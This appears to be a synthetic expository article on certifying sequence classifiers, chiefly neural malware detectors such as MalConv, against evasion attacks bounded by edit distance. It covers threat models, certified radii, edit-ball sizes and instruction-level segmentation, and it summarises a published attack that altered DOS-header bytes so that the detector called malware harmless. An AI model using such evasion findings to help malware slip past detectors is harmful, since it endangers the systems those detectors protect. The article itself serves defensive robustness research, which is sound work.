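# Edit distance as a threat model for sequence classifiers

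## Sequence classifiers, evasion attacks and threat models

A sequence classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a class to a finite sequence of symbols of any length. Examples include spam filters, topic labellers for news articles and many malware detectors. An attacker who controls the input may alter the sequence to try to make the model misclassify it. How well a classifier resists such attacks depends on how much the attacker is allowed to change. One way to set that limit is by edit distance, the smallest number of single-symbol substitutions, insertions and deletions that turns one sequence into another.

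In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) altered 60 malicious Windows programs by changing only bytes in the DOS header, an opening section kept for compatibility with old systems and now almost entirely ignored by Windows. They could change up to 58 bytes per file. MalConv, a well-known neural network for malware detection, classified 52 of the 60 altered programs as harmless. The network was a cut-down version with a one-megabyte input instead of two, so 58 bytes was less than one ten-thousandth of its maximum input. The sample was small, and the researchers note that a human expert would not be fooled.

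### MalConv

*Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) introduced MalConv, which classifies a Windows program from the raw bytes of its file without running it, an approach called static analysis. Dynamic analysis instead runs the program in a monitored environment, which takes far more computation and can fail when the malware detects the monitoring and changes its behaviour.

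The network takes in about two million bytes. Shorter files are padded with a symbol that is not a byte value, and longer files are truncated. An embedding layer replaces each byte with a vector of eight learned numbers. 128 filters scan the file in non-overlapping windows of 500 bytes, and a pooling step keeps only each filter's strongest response, regardless of its position in the file. The final layers turn these responses into a probability of malware. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) describes a set-up in which a file counts as malware if this probability is at least 0.5.

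MalConv reached 88.1% and 89.6% balanced accuracy (which weights benign and malicious files equally) on two test sets when trained on 400,000 files, and 94.0% and 90.9% when trained on two million. It is no longer the most accurate detector of its type. *Bytes to Threats* (Eljamal and Hendawi, 2026) measured 95.71% accuracy for MalConv and 98.35% for a newer transformer network. MalConv remains the usual baseline, though, and still does well on unaltered files. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) ranked it second of 30 Windows detectors on clean test data, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed malware and false alarms) of 0.99. Under attack, its robustness score was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.80 for the best detector.

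Raff and colleagues had expected MalConv to be harder to circumvent than older models that match exact short runs of bytes. But in their own analysis, between 58% and 61% of the regions that drove the network's decisions lay in the file's header. Demetrio and colleagues later estimated how much each byte contributed to the output and found that header fields contributed more than the program's code. They concluded that the network had partly learned a spurious correlation between a file's class and how its header looks.

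### The formal definition

Let Ω be a finite alphabet, and let Ω* be the set of all finite sequences over Ω, including the empty one. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, define a sequence classifier as a function

f : Ω* → {0, …, K − 1}

that sends every such sequence to one of K classes. For malware detection Ω is the set of 256 byte values and K is 2, with 0 for benign and 1 for malicious. For text, Ω might be a vocabulary of words. The elements of the sequence, as the attacker's changes count them, are its tokens: bytes in one case, words in the other.

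MalConv fits this definition despite its fixed input size because f includes the padding and cropping. The classifier f must have a value for every sequence so that we can study how the prediction changes when a file grows or shrinks.

### Evasion and the threat model

In an evasion attack, the attacker modifies the input to a trained model until the prediction changes, without altering the training data or the model's parameters. The modified input is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency's taxonomy, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with training. It also lists evasions of commercial security products, including Cylance's malware detector, and classifies them as researchers' demonstrations rather than attacks in the wild.

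A claim that a classifier withstands evasion must specify the attacker. A threat model does this by stating the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that a defence without a threat model is either impossible or trivial to refute, because nobody can tell whether a given attack was allowed. The threat model also limits what attackers can claim. If a defender claims robustness to 20 edits, an attack that needs 500 is worth knowing about but does not refute the claim.

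In malware detection, the attacker usually wants a malicious file to pass as benign and has little reason to make a harmless program look malicious. Other tasks call for a broader goal, such as causing any change of class or a change to one particular class.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from black-box access, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs, to white-box access, where the attacker has the model itself. Real attackers often have less than full access, but security researchers assume it anyway, following Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a system should stay secure when everything about its design is public, since designs leak. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who has unlimited computation and knows the model completely, including the method of defence and the source of any randomness in it. The assumption of unlimited computation is more reasonable than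 it sounds. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that if an attack on one model takes a second and an equally successful attack on another takes ten, the second model is slower to attack but no more robust.

That leaves capability as the only limit. The attacker can make at most r edits to the input, of the kinds the threat model allows, and can choose them perfectly. Some limit is necessary because an attacker who could change everything could replace the malware with a text editor, which a good detector should classify as benign. But Carlini and colleagues observe that a malware author needs the program to stay malicious and escape detection, and may not care at all how much it changes. Limiting the number of edits therefore needs a separate justification.

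### Certificates

If every published attack fails against a detector, that is evidence only about those attacks. A new attack may be designed specifically for that detector, and defences have a poor record against such attacks. By Huang and colleagues' count, months before a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, attackers had already defeated the defences in six of the nine defence papers it had accepted, and another thirteen defences were defeated shortly after.

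Random testing does not help much either. A model that fails on one input in a billion has about a 0.1% chance of showing a failure in a million random trials, but an attacker with full knowledge needs only one failure. Trying every possible alteration is feasible for a single edit, since a file of 10,240 bytes has about 2.6 million variants that differ from it in exactly one byte. It soon becomes infeasible as the number of edits grows, with more than 10^606 files within 128 edits of a file that size.

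A certificate replaces the trials with a proof. Given an input x and a set N(x) of sequences around it, a certificate is a guarantee that

f(x) = f(x′) for every x′ in N(x).

If N(x) contains every input the attacker can reach, and none of those inputs evades the classifier, then the attacker's skill and computing power don't matter. The threat model can therefore assume that the attacker has extensive knowledge.

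The certificates that researchers have obtained for networks like MalConv usually hold with a stated probability, such as 95%, because the proofs rely on random sampling. They are also conservative, since the method may fail to certify an input even when no adversarial example exists.

The certified radius at an input is the largest number of edits that the method can certify. It is a lower bound on the true margin, while a successful attack gives an upper bound. For each of the 52 files that evaded MalConv, some version within 58 edits is misclassified, so no correct proof about that network could give any of those files a radius of 58 or more. A radius of 20, if proved, would place the nearest misclassified version between 21 and 58 edits away, and a better attack or proof would narrow that range.

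A certificate guarantees a constant prediction, but that prediction may be wrong. If a detector classifies a piece of malware as benign, a large certified radius means only that the mistake is stable. Certified accuracy at radius r accounts for this by measuring the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least r. For example, if a model classifies nine of ten test files correctly and six of those nine have a certified radius of at least 50, its certified accuracy at radius 50 is 60%. The misclassified file never counts, however large its radius. Certified accuracy never rises as r grows, so authors usually plot it as a curve. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), which used the measure for images, calls its own values approximate because the certificates hold only with high probability.

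### Why the limit used for images fails

Most work on certificates has dealt with images, where the attacker's limit takes a different form. An image of fixed size is a vector x of d numbers, one for each pixel value. The attacker adds a vector δ whose norm, a measure of its size, must stay below some ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, for instance, no pixel value may change by more than ε. The rationale is that a faint change in brightness does not alter what the image shows. Carlini and colleagues call even this threat model a highly limited account of real attackers, useful mainly because it is well defined.

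Adding a perturbation of small norm is not well defined for program files. Huang and colleagues give the example of adding the vector (−0.09, 0.07, 0.01, 0.1) to the four hexadecimal bytes 78, 74, 2D, 00. The vector is small in any norm, but the sum is meaningless as a file because bytes hold only integers. The first byte, 120 in decimal, would become 119.91.

Even if we allow only whole-number changes, the norm still treats 116 and 117 as close neighbours. In the machine code of Intel processors, these two bytes can mean "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal". Elsewhere in the same file, they may be the letters t and u, or part of an icon. Bytes are labels, so the numerical distance between them has no fixed meaning. This is why Raff and colleagues gave MalConv an embedding layer instead of feeding it the byte values as numbers.

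Counting the positions at which two files differ, regardless of the values, avoids that problem but doesn't handle files of different lengths. One vector can be subtracted from another only if both have the same number of entries, so the norm distance between a file and a copy with one byte inserted is undefined. Padding both files to a common length makes the distance computable but not useful. Moving the first of the four bytes above to the end gives 74, 2D, 00, 78, which differs from the original at all four positions, although the change takes only one deletion and one insertion. In a real program, a single byte inserted near the start can alter almost every position after it. It also shifts the content of every later 500-byte window that MalConv's filters scan.

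The norm can also be applied after the embedding layer, where each byte has become a vector of real numbers and small additions make sense. But the attacker edits the file, not the embedding. Most points near an embedded byte correspond to no byte, and inserting a byte moves every later vector by one place, which can add up to a very large distance. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that certificates of this type typically do not cover even one edit.

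The attacks on malware detectors in Ponte and colleagues' benchmark overwrite bytes in some cases and insert them in others, up to several megabytes. To put them on one scale, the researchers express each attack's budget as a Levenshtein distance, the edit distance in which a substitution, an insertion and a deletion each count as one edit.

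## Counting substitutions, insertions and deletions

Levenshtein distance belongs to a family of edit distances that differ in which of three operations they allow: deletion (del), insertion (ins) and substitution (sub). Huang and colleagues let the set of allowed operations, O, be any combination of these three. An attacker who can only overwrite bytes has O = {sub}, and one who can overwrite and add bytes but not remove them has O = {sub, ins}.

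The edit distance from x to x′, written dist_O(x → x′), is the smallest number of operations from O that turns x into x′. If no series of allowed operations does so, the distance is infinite. The edit ball of radius r around x is the set of all sequences within that distance:

B_r(x; O) = {x′ in Ω* : dist_O(x → x′) ≤ r}.

A certificate against an attacker with r edits has to cover every sequence within edit distance r of the original. The distance depends only on the two sequences, not on the edits the attacker actually made. If an attacker inserts 300 bytes into a file and later removes 290 of them, the resulting file is at most ten edits from the original.

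Edit distance also depends on what counts as an element. Turning "align" into "assign" takes two edits if the elements are letters and one if they are words. The elements of a program can be its bytes or, more coarsely, its machine instructions. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024), a method for certifying text classifiers, allows for a text that can be split one way for counting the attacker's edits and another way for input to the model.

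### Computing the distance

*The String-to-String Correction Problem* (Wagner and Fischer, 1974) presents an algorithm for computing edit distance, with spelling correction as one intended use. The algorithm first solves the problem for short prefixes of the two sequences, then extends them one element at a time.

Let D(i, j) be the Levenshtein distance from the first i elements of x to the first j elements of x′. Reducing i elements to nothing takes i deletions, and building j elements from nothing takes j insertions, so

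D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j.

For all other cells,

D(i, j) = min { D(i − 1, j − 1) + c, D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1 },

where c is 0 if the i-th element of x equals the j-th element of x′, and 1 if it does not.

The first term covers the case where the last element of x becomes the last element of x′, either unchanged or by substitution. In the second, the attacker deletes the last element of x, and in the third, the attacker inserts the last element of x′. There are no other cases, because edits never reorder the surviving elements. If we draw a line from each surviving element of x to its place in x′, no two lines cross. Lines joining the two last elements to different partners would cross, so either a line joins the last elements to each other or at least one of them has no line.

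The bytes (85, 139, 236, 131, 236, 92) are a typical opening of a function in 32-bit Intel machine code. This example inserts 144, which on its own is an instruction to do nothing, in front of them. The table gives D for the first three bytes of the original (down the side) and the first four bytes of the altered sequence (along the top).

| | empty | 144 | 85 | 139 | 236 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
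| **empty** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **85** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **139** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **236** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the cell where 85 meets 85, the bytes match, so the 1 carries over from the cell diagonally above and to the left. The same happens where 139 meets 139 and where 236 meets 236, which leaves 1 in the bottom right corner. The three remaining bytes also match and add nothing, so the distance for the whole example is 1.

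The table also shows which edits achieve the minimum. We start in the bottom right corner and trace back through the cells that supplied each value. Three diagonal steps, each a match, take us to the 1 in the top row, and the next step, to the left, is the insertion of 144.

Filling in the table takes time proportional to the product of the two lengths. For two files of two million bytes each, about the most that MalConv reads, the table has four trillion cells. Most of them are unnecessary for checking whether the distance is at most r. Each edit changes the length by at most one, so D(i, j) is at least the difference between i and j, and only cells in which i and j differ by r or less can affect the result. With r = 128, that leaves about half a billion cells. Measuring how far one altered file lies from its original is therefore practical even for large programs.

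### Levenshtein distance and Hamming distance

With O = {sub}, the edit distance is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. Substitutions cannot change the length, so the Hamming distance between the six bytes above and the seven-byte version is infinite. Padding the shorter sequence makes a comparison by position possible:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
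|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85 | 139 | 236 | 131 | 236 | 92 | padding |
| Altered | 144 | 85 | 139 | 236 | 131 | 236 | 92 |

All seven positions differ, although the attacker made one edit.

Levenshtein distance allows every substitution that Hamming distance allows, so for sequences of equal length it is never larger than Hamming distance. Every Hamming ball therefore lies inside the Levenshtein ball of the same radius, and a Levenshtein certificate of radius r is also a Hamming certificate of radius r. The header attack by Demetrio and colleagues overwrote up to 58 bytes without changing the file's length, so it falls inside both balls at radius 58.

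A Hamming certificate of any radius guarantees nothing about a file with one extra byte. Similarly, several methods certify text classifiers against a fixed number of word substitutions, and Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker can void any such certificate by inserting a single word, as some published attacks do. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same reason for measuring changes to a language model's input by Levenshtein distance: typing errors and added or missing words insert and delete tokens, which the Hamming metric does not cover.

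### The seven sets of operations

Substitution, insertion and deletion can form seven non-empty sets of operations, and each set describes a different attacker. In the table, a subsequence of x is any sequence that can be made from x using only deletions, so the remaining elements keep their order but need not have been adjacent in x.

| Allowed operations | Sequences the attacker can reach from x, given enough edits | Symmetric? | Usual name of the distance |
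|---|---|---|---|
| sub | those of the same length | yes | Hamming |
| ins | those that have x as a subsequence | no | episode |
| del | the subsequences of x | no | |
| ins, sub | those at least as long as x | no | |
| del, sub | those no longer than x | no | |
| del, ins | all | yes | longest common subsequence |
| del, ins, sub | all | yes | Levenshtein |

According to Navarro's *A Guided Tour to Approximate String Matching*, a distance is symmetric if every allowed operation has an allowed reverse at the same cost. One substitution can reverse another, but only a deletion can reverse an insertion, and vice versa. The distance is therefore symmetric if O contains both insertion and deletion, or neither. If O contains just one of them, the length can change in only one direction. An attacker with O = {del, sub} can turn our seven bytes into the original six with one deletion, but cannot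 turn the six back into the seven.

The names vary more than the table suggests. *On the Size of Balls and Anticodes of Small Diameter* (Bar-Lev, Etzion and Yaakobi, 2022) follows a convention from coding theory in which "Levenshtein distance" allows only insertions and deletions, while "edit distance" also allows substitutions. In the literature on certificates, Levenshtein distance includes substitutions, as it does here.

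Adding an operation to O can shorten a distance but never lengthen it. A larger set of operations therefore gives a ball at least as large, so a certificate for that set also holds for every attacker who has only some of those operations. A defender who doesn't know which operations an attacker will use can choose the full set to cover all seven cases, but a proof tailored to a weaker attacker may reach a larger radius.

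All seven distances obey the triangle inequality, so going from x to z by way of y never takes fewer edits than the shortest direct route. A certificate for a clean file therefore implies a smaller one for nearby altered files. If a detector's prediction is constant within 128 edits of a clean file and an attacker makes 20 edits, every file within 108 edits of the altered file is still within 128 of the clean one. The prediction is therefore constant within at least 108 edits of the altered file.

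### From the clean input to the attacked one

For the four asymmetric sets, a threat model must specify the direction in which edits are counted. The ball defined above uses edits from the clean input x to the attacked input x′. *AdaptDel* (Huang et al.) uses the same convention and writes the distance with an arrow to show the direction. Under this convention, "insertion-only" describes an attacker who makes the file longer.

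The same research group's earlier papers count differently. The derivation in *RS-Del* by Huang and colleagues counts the edits that turn the perturbed sequence back into the clean one. If the attacker inserted three bytes, undoing this takes three deletions, so O = {del} in those formulas describes an attacker who inserts. The direction doesn't affect the Levenshtein results, because the full set of edit operations is symmetric. But the formulas for the certified radius differ between insertion-only and deletion-only attackers, so anyone who uses one from a paper has to check which direction it counts.

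Distinguishing the two directions also matters in practice. A researcher testing a detector usually starts with a clean file and asks what an attacker could make of it. A detector in use receives a file that an attacker may already have altered, and its operator doesn't have the original. The operator wants to know that the detector would make the same prediction for the original as for the received file. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues take the operator's view and define the ball around a received text as the set of originals from which the attacker could have produced it.

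Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, call this set the inverse ball. In the notation used here it is

B_r⁻¹(y; O) = {x : y is in B_r(x; O)},

the set of all sequences x from which the attacker can reach y. For a symmetric distance, it is the same as the ordinary ball. For an insertion-only attacker, the inverse ball around y contains what remains after deleting up to r elements from y, which is exactly the deletion-only ball. For a deletion-only attacker it is the insertion-only ball.

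Suppose an attacker can insert one byte and the detector receives the seven bytes beginning with 144. The original was either this sequence or one of the six-byte sequences made by deleting one of its bytes. A certificate covering those candidates would show that the insertion, if there was one, had not changed the prediction. A certificate for the insertion-only ball around the received bytes would instead cover seven-byte and eight-byte sequences, so even if correct, it would give no information about a six-byte original.

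### Longest common subsequences

With O = {del, ins}, the attacker has no direct way to substitute an element and must delete it and insert another in its place. The distance then depends on how much of x can survive in x′. The longest sequence obtainable from both by deletions is their longest common subsequence. If its length is L, the cheapest route deletes the |x| − L elements of x outside it and inserts the |x′| − L elements of x′ that are missing, so

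dist_LCS(x, x′) = |x| + |x′| − 2L.

In the byte example, all six original bytes remain, and the distance is 6 + 7 − 12 = 1. Wagner and Fischer noted that their algorithm also finds L, the length of the longest common subsequence. If a substitution counts as 2 edits instead of 1, it never gives a lower total than a deletion plus an insertion, and the table yields the longest-common-subsequence distance.

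That exchange of one substitution for two other edits ties the two distances together:

dist_Lev ≤ dist_LCS ≤ 2 · dist_Lev.

The left-hand inequality holds because the Levenshtein attacker can also make substitutions. The right-hand one holds because replacing every substitution in a shortest series of Levenshtein edits with a deletion and an insertion at most doubles the count. A single insertion gives equality on the left, since it counts as 1 in both distances. A single substitution gives equality on the right, since it counts as 1 in Levenshtein distance and 2 when only insertions and deletions are allowed.

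Chauve and Zhang (2025), in *On the size of the neighborhoods of a word*, use the pair "align" and "assign" to illustrate Levenshtein distance, and it happens to fall between the limits. Writing the words one above the other, with a dash for a gap, shows the edits:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | l | i | g | n |
| a | s | s | i | g | n |

Changing "align" to "assign" takes one substitution and one insertion, so the Levenshtein distance is 2. If only insertions and deletions are allowed, the distance is 5 + 6 − 2 × 4 = 3, because the words have five and six letters and their longest common subsequence, "aign", has four.

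These inequalities let us convert certificates. If a prediction is constant within a longest-common-subsequence distance of 2r, it is also constant within a Levenshtein distance of r. The common subsequence is also central to Huang and colleagues' proof, because if two files share a long subsequence, random deletions can turn both into the same shorter sequence.

### Weights and swaps

The recurrence also works with edit weights other than 1. Wagner and Fischer allow a separate weight for each operation and each pair of symbols. They suggest that a spelling corrector might give a lower weight to typing S instead of A than to typing Y instead of A, because A and S are adjacent on the keyboard. In a threat model, higher weights could represent changes that are harder for the attacker to make.

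A certificate for unweighted edits still applies to an attacker whose edits are weighted, but it can cover more sequences than necessary. If the smallest edit weight is w and the attacker's budget is b, the attacker can make at most b/w edits. With a weight of 1 for insertions, a weight of 4 for deletions and substitutions, and a budget of 40, the attacker can make at most 40 edits, so a certificate of radius 40 is enough. That certificate also covers sequences that need 40 substitutions, although this attacker can make at most 10.

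Some edit distances add a fourth operation, the swap of two neighbouring elements. Navarro cites a finding from the 1960s that one insertion, deletion, substitution or swap is enough to correct 80% of spelling errors. Levenshtein distance does not include swaps, so it counts turning "teh" into "the" as two edits. An attacker who makes r edits, swaps included, therefore stays within Levenshtein distance 2r of the original, and a Levenshtein certificate of that radius covers the attack.

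### How many sequences lie within r edits

An edit ball is finite because no sequence in it has more than |x| + r elements. Its size determines how many sequences a certificate must cover and whether testing each one is feasible. Much of what mathematicians know about these sizes comes from coding theory, which studies how to recover a message after a channel has corrupted it. Bar-Lev and colleagues took up the question because of DNA data storage, where errors substitute, insert and delete symbols.

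Let q be the number of symbols in the alphabet, n the length of x, and C(n, i) the number of ways to choose i positions out of n. With substitutions alone, we choose up to r positions and give each of them one of the q − 1 other symbols, so the ball contains

1 + C(n, 1)·(q − 1) + C(n, 2)·(q − 1)² + … + C(n, r)·(q − 1)^r

sequences. For our six bytes and r = 1, that is 1 + 6·255 = 1,531. The content of the sequence plays no part in the count.

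Insertions are harder to count because different insertions can produce the same sequence. A six-byte sequence has seven places to insert a byte, and there are 256 possible bytes, which makes 1,792 possible insertions. But inserting an 85 just before an existing 85 gives the same sequence as inserting it just after. Each of the six bytes causes one such duplicate, which leaves 1,786 different results.

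Six zero bytes give the same total by a different route. There, all seven ways of inserting another zero coincide, and the other 7·255 insertions are all different, for a total of 1,786 again. Vladimir Levenshtein proved that this holds in general. The number of sequences that result from exactly r insertions is

1 + C(n + r, 1)·(q − 1) + … + C(n + r, r)·(q − 1)^r,

whatever the original sequence was.

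For deletions, the number of possible results depends on the sequence's content. Removing one byte from our example can give six different sequences, while removing one byte from six zeros always gives five zeros. Deleting any element of a run, which is a maximal stretch of identical neighbours, gives the same result, so a single deletion has as many possible results as the sequence has runs.

For more than one deletion, the number of runs gives only bounds. If x has ρ runs, Bar-Lev and colleagues report that exactly r deletions produce at least

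1 + C(ρ − r, 1) + … + C(ρ − r, r)

and at most C(ρ + r − 1, r) different sequences. With six runs and two deletions, the bounds are 11 and 21. Our six bytes have 14 results. There are 15 pairs of bytes to delete, but deleting 131 together with either of the two 236s leaves the same four bytes.

The Levenshtein ball of radius 1 around the six bytes contains the original, 1,530 sequences with one substitution, 1,786 with one insertion and 6 with one deletion, 3,323 in all. These groups don't overlap, because a substitution keeps the length the same, an insertion adds one byte and a deletion removes one. At larger radii, different types of edits can be combined, and many combinations produce the same sequence. Bar-Lev and colleagues say little is known about the size of such balls for arbitrary sequences and radii, even when only insertions and deletions are allowed.

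However, a lower bound on ball size is available. *Unary Words Have the Smallest Levenshtein k-Neighbourhoods* (Charalampopoulos, Pissis and colleagues, 2020) proves that among all sequences of a given length, those that repeat a single symbol have the smallest Levenshtein balls. *Minimum size of insertion/deletion/substitution balls* (2025) shows that these sequences also give the minimum when an attacker makes a set number of edits of each kind.

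The ball around a repeated byte is easy to count, because a sequence's membership depends only on its length and on how many of its bytes differ from the repeated one. Huang and colleagues use the resulting bound for byte sequences:

|B_r(x)| ≥ Σ_{i = 0}^{r} 255^i · Σ_{j = i − r}^{r} C(|x| + j, i) ≥ 255^r.

In the double sum, j is the change in length and i is the number of bytes that differ from the repeated byte. There are C(|x| + j, i) ways to place those bytes and 255 possible values for each. When the attacker shortens the sequence, the deletions use up part of the budget, so j starts at i − r.

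For six bytes and r = 1, the double sum gives 3,318, five fewer than the true count for our example. The whole difference comes from deletions, since deleting any one byte from a run of six identical bytes gives the same result. A Levenshtein automaton, which accepts exactly the sequences within r edits of a given one, can produce exact counts for larger radii, but this requires a lot of computation. In their work on text, Huang and colleagues found that exact counts improved on the lower bound by only about one order of magnitude, and they used the bound to compare certificates.

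### Checking every member

Running the classifier on every sequence in the ball is feasible only for very small radii. A detector that classified a thousand files a second would need about an hour and a half for the 5.2 million sequences within one edit of a 10,240-byte file, and more than 300 years for the ten trillion or more within two edits.

At radius 128, the simplest form of the bound, 255^r, gives 255^128, or about 10^308, for a file of any length. At a billion classifications a second, classifying that many files would take about 10^299 seconds, compared with roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds since the Big Bang. The earlier figure of more than 10^606 for a 10,240-byte file comes from the double sum, which accounts for the file's length.

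An attacker limited to substitutions can still reach about 10^605 files within 128 edits of a 10,240-byte file, and one limited to insertions can reach about 10^606. But with deletions alone, the count depends on the file. If all 10,240 bytes are identical, the deletion-only ball of radius 128 has just 129 members, one for each number of deletions from 0 to 128, and checking them all would take a fraction of a second. For a file of the same length with 5,000 runs, the ball has more than 10^255 members.

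The same figures apply to a deployed detector that must withstand an insertion-only attacker, because the possible originals of a received file form its deletion-only ball. Our seven received bytes have eight candidates at radius 1, including the received sequence itself, while an attacker starting from the six-byte original had 1,786 insertions to choose from. The detector's search is much smaller, but it is still infeasible at radius 128 for any file with thousands of runs.

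The search can't skip part of the edit-distance ball unless something about the classifier shows that its answer can't change there, because a neural network could in principle give a different answer on a single file. A usable certificate therefore has to draw a conclusion about every file in the ball while classifying far fewer of them. The method of Huang and colleagues needs between about a thousand and ten thousand classifications.

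## Edits to whole blocks instead of single tokens

Counting single-byte edits can overstate an attacker's work, because a machine instruction often takes several bytes and an attacker may add, remove or replace whole instructions. To count each of these changes as one edit, we divide the sequence into contiguous groups of tokens, called blocks, and treat each block as one element.

The rule that makes the cuts is the segmentation. It turns a token sequence x into a block sequence

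seg(x) = (b₁, b₂, …, bₘ),

and joining the blocks in order gives x again. Any two files then have two distances:

d_token(x, x′) = dist_O(x → x′)

d_block(x, x′) = dist_O(seg(x) → seg(x′)).

The same recurrence computes both, with blocks in place of bytes in the second case.

The six bytes from the earlier example form three instructions:

85 | 139 236 | 131 236 92

In the assembly sequence `push ebp; mov ebp, esp; sub esp, 5Ch`, deleting the second instruction takes one block edit or two single-byte edits.

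An attacker who edits bytes can also delete half an instruction. If the attacker deletes only the 139, the remaining 236 is itself a complete instruction, which reads a byte from a hardware port. If the attacker deletes only the 236, the 139 becomes the start of a different, six-byte instruction that includes all three bytes of the old sub instruction and the next two bytes of the file.

### Cutting a program with a disassembler

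Huang and colleagues used the disassembler Ghidra to cut Windows programs into blocks. A disassembler translates machine code into readable instructions, so it has to find where each instruction begins and ends. Each instruction became one block, and every byte outside an instruction remained a single element. The bytes 77 and 90, which open every Windows program, therefore count as two elements, while the three-byte instruction 131 236 92 counts as one. The researchers mention that header fields, data and padding could also be grouped into blocks.

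Their certification method randomly deletes elements from many copies of a file and classifies each copy. If the elements are bytes, the deletions can leave fragments of instructions. In their illustration, the second instruction disappears and the third loses its last byte, 92, so the remaining 131 236 would take whatever byte comes next as its operand. If the elements are instructions, each one is either kept whole or deleted.

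### What a radius in blocks covers

An attacker with r block edits can replace r instructions of any length. Intel instructions are at most 15 bytes long, so replacing one can take up to 15 byte edits. A radius of 128 blocks therefore includes some changes that would need 1,920 byte edits, far more than a radius of 128 bytes allows. For this reason, Huang and colleagues describe the instruction-level guarantee as arguably stronger at equal radius.

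They also write that cutting a file into blocks excludes edits within a block. This is true for an attacker who can only delete, because that attacker cannot remove half an instruction. But an attacker who can substitute may replace the block 139 236 with the single byte 236 in one edit, provided that 236 is in the alphabet of blocks. The formula for the certified radius doesn't depend on which blocks the alphabet contains, so the certificate covers this substitution too.

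The alphabet does have to be finite, since the definition of a sequence classifier requires it. If no block has more than M bytes, there are

256 + 256² + … + 256^M

possible blocks. For M = 15 that is about 1.3 × 10³⁶, which is enormous but finite. Without a limit on length, the number of possible blocks is infinite.

Block size also needs a limit for the radius to mean anything. If a whole file could be one block, a single substitution could turn it into any other file, and only a classifier that gave every file the same label could have a certificate of radius 1. The problem is milder when a long stretch of data or padding counts as one block, but one edit can still replace all of it, so a segmentation that groups data has to cut long stretches into pieces.

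### When one edit moves every boundary

So far we have assumed that the cuts stay in place when the attacker changes a token. Whether they do depends on the segmentation.

Suppose it cuts after every fourth symbol. The sequence ABCDEFGHIJKL becomes

ABCD | EFGH | IJKL.

Inserting X at the front gives

XABC | DEFG | HIJK | L.

None of the original blocks remains, and turning the old block sequence into the new one takes three substitutions and one insertion, so one token edit requires four block edits. In a file of 10,240 bytes with no repeated content, the same insertion would require 2,561 block edits. A certificate with a radius of 128 blocks would not cover it, even though the attacker added only one byte.

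Splitting text at spaces works better. Removing the space in "not able" produces "notable", which takes two word edits, one deletion and one substitution. No single-character edit requires more than two, because a space separates only two words and the other words keep their boundaries.

To convert a radius in blocks to a radius in tokens, we need a number L such that

d_block(x, x′) ≤ L · d_token(x, x′)

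for every sequence x′ the attacker might produce. Suppose the prediction is constant within R block edits of x, and the attacker makes at most ⌊R/L⌋ token edits, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Then

d_block(x, x′) ≤ L · ⌊R/L⌋ ≤ R,

so x′ lies inside the certified set. The token radius is therefore at least ⌊R/L⌋. For words, L is 2, and a radius of 9 words guarantees a radius of 4 characters.

If every single token edit can be reproduced with at most L block edits, then by the triangle inequality, a series of k token edits gives a sequence within block distance kL of the original file. The bound of L must hold at the k − 1 intermediate sequences as well as at the original file, because each edit after the first starts from one of them.

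Some segmentations meet this condition by design. Gańczorz, Gawrychowski and colleagues (2018), in *Edit Distance with Block Operations*, use a rule that divides the alphabet into two halves. It groups each run of a repeated letter into one block, then pairs any letter from the first half with a letter from the second half that directly follows it. The remaining letters stand alone. If A, C, E, G, I and K are in the first half and the other letters in the second, the example becomes

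AB | CD | EF | GH | IJ | KL,

and inserting X at the front gives

X | AB | CD | EF | GH | IJ | KL.

This takes one block edit, compared with four for fixed-length blocks. Each cut depends only on nearby letters, so the rule cuts a stretch of text the same way wherever it occurs, except for a few blocks at either end. The researchers call this local consistency and use it to speed up comparisons of long strings. For a certificate, we would also have to cap the run length to keep the alphabet finite.

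### How quickly disassembly realigns

Instructions are harder to separate than words because machine code contains no spaces. *Exploiting Control-flow Enforcement Technology for Sound and Precise Static Binary Disassembly* (2025) explains that an instruction for 64-bit Intel processors can begin at any byte. The end of one instruction determines where the next begins, so a decoding error can carry over to the instructions after it.

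In practice the error usually disappears quickly. Linn and Debray (2003), in *Obfuscation of Executable Code to Improve Resistance to Static Disassembly*, describe disassembly of 32-bit Intel code as self-repairing, and found that it often realigned within one or two instructions. They illustrate this with three instructions, of four, four and three bytes, disassembled from one, two or three bytes late. Starting late has the same effect as deleting the skipped bytes, so we can use their example to compare the two distances. In the table, each pair of brackets encloses one instruction.

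| Bytes deleted from the front | Instructions found | Block edits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (139 68 36 4) (3 68 36 12) (131 232 6) | 0 |
| 1 | (68) (36 4) (3 68 36 12) (131 232 6) | 2 |
| 2 | (36 4) (3 68 36 12) (131 232 6) | 1 |
| 3 | (4 3) (68) (36 12) (131 232 6) | 3 |
| 4 | (3 68 36 12) (131 232 6) | 1 |

Deleting one byte causes more block edits than deleting two, because the first instruction's three remaining bytes split into two instructions, while the bytes that remain after two deletions form only one. In every row, the disassembler has realigned by the third original instruction.

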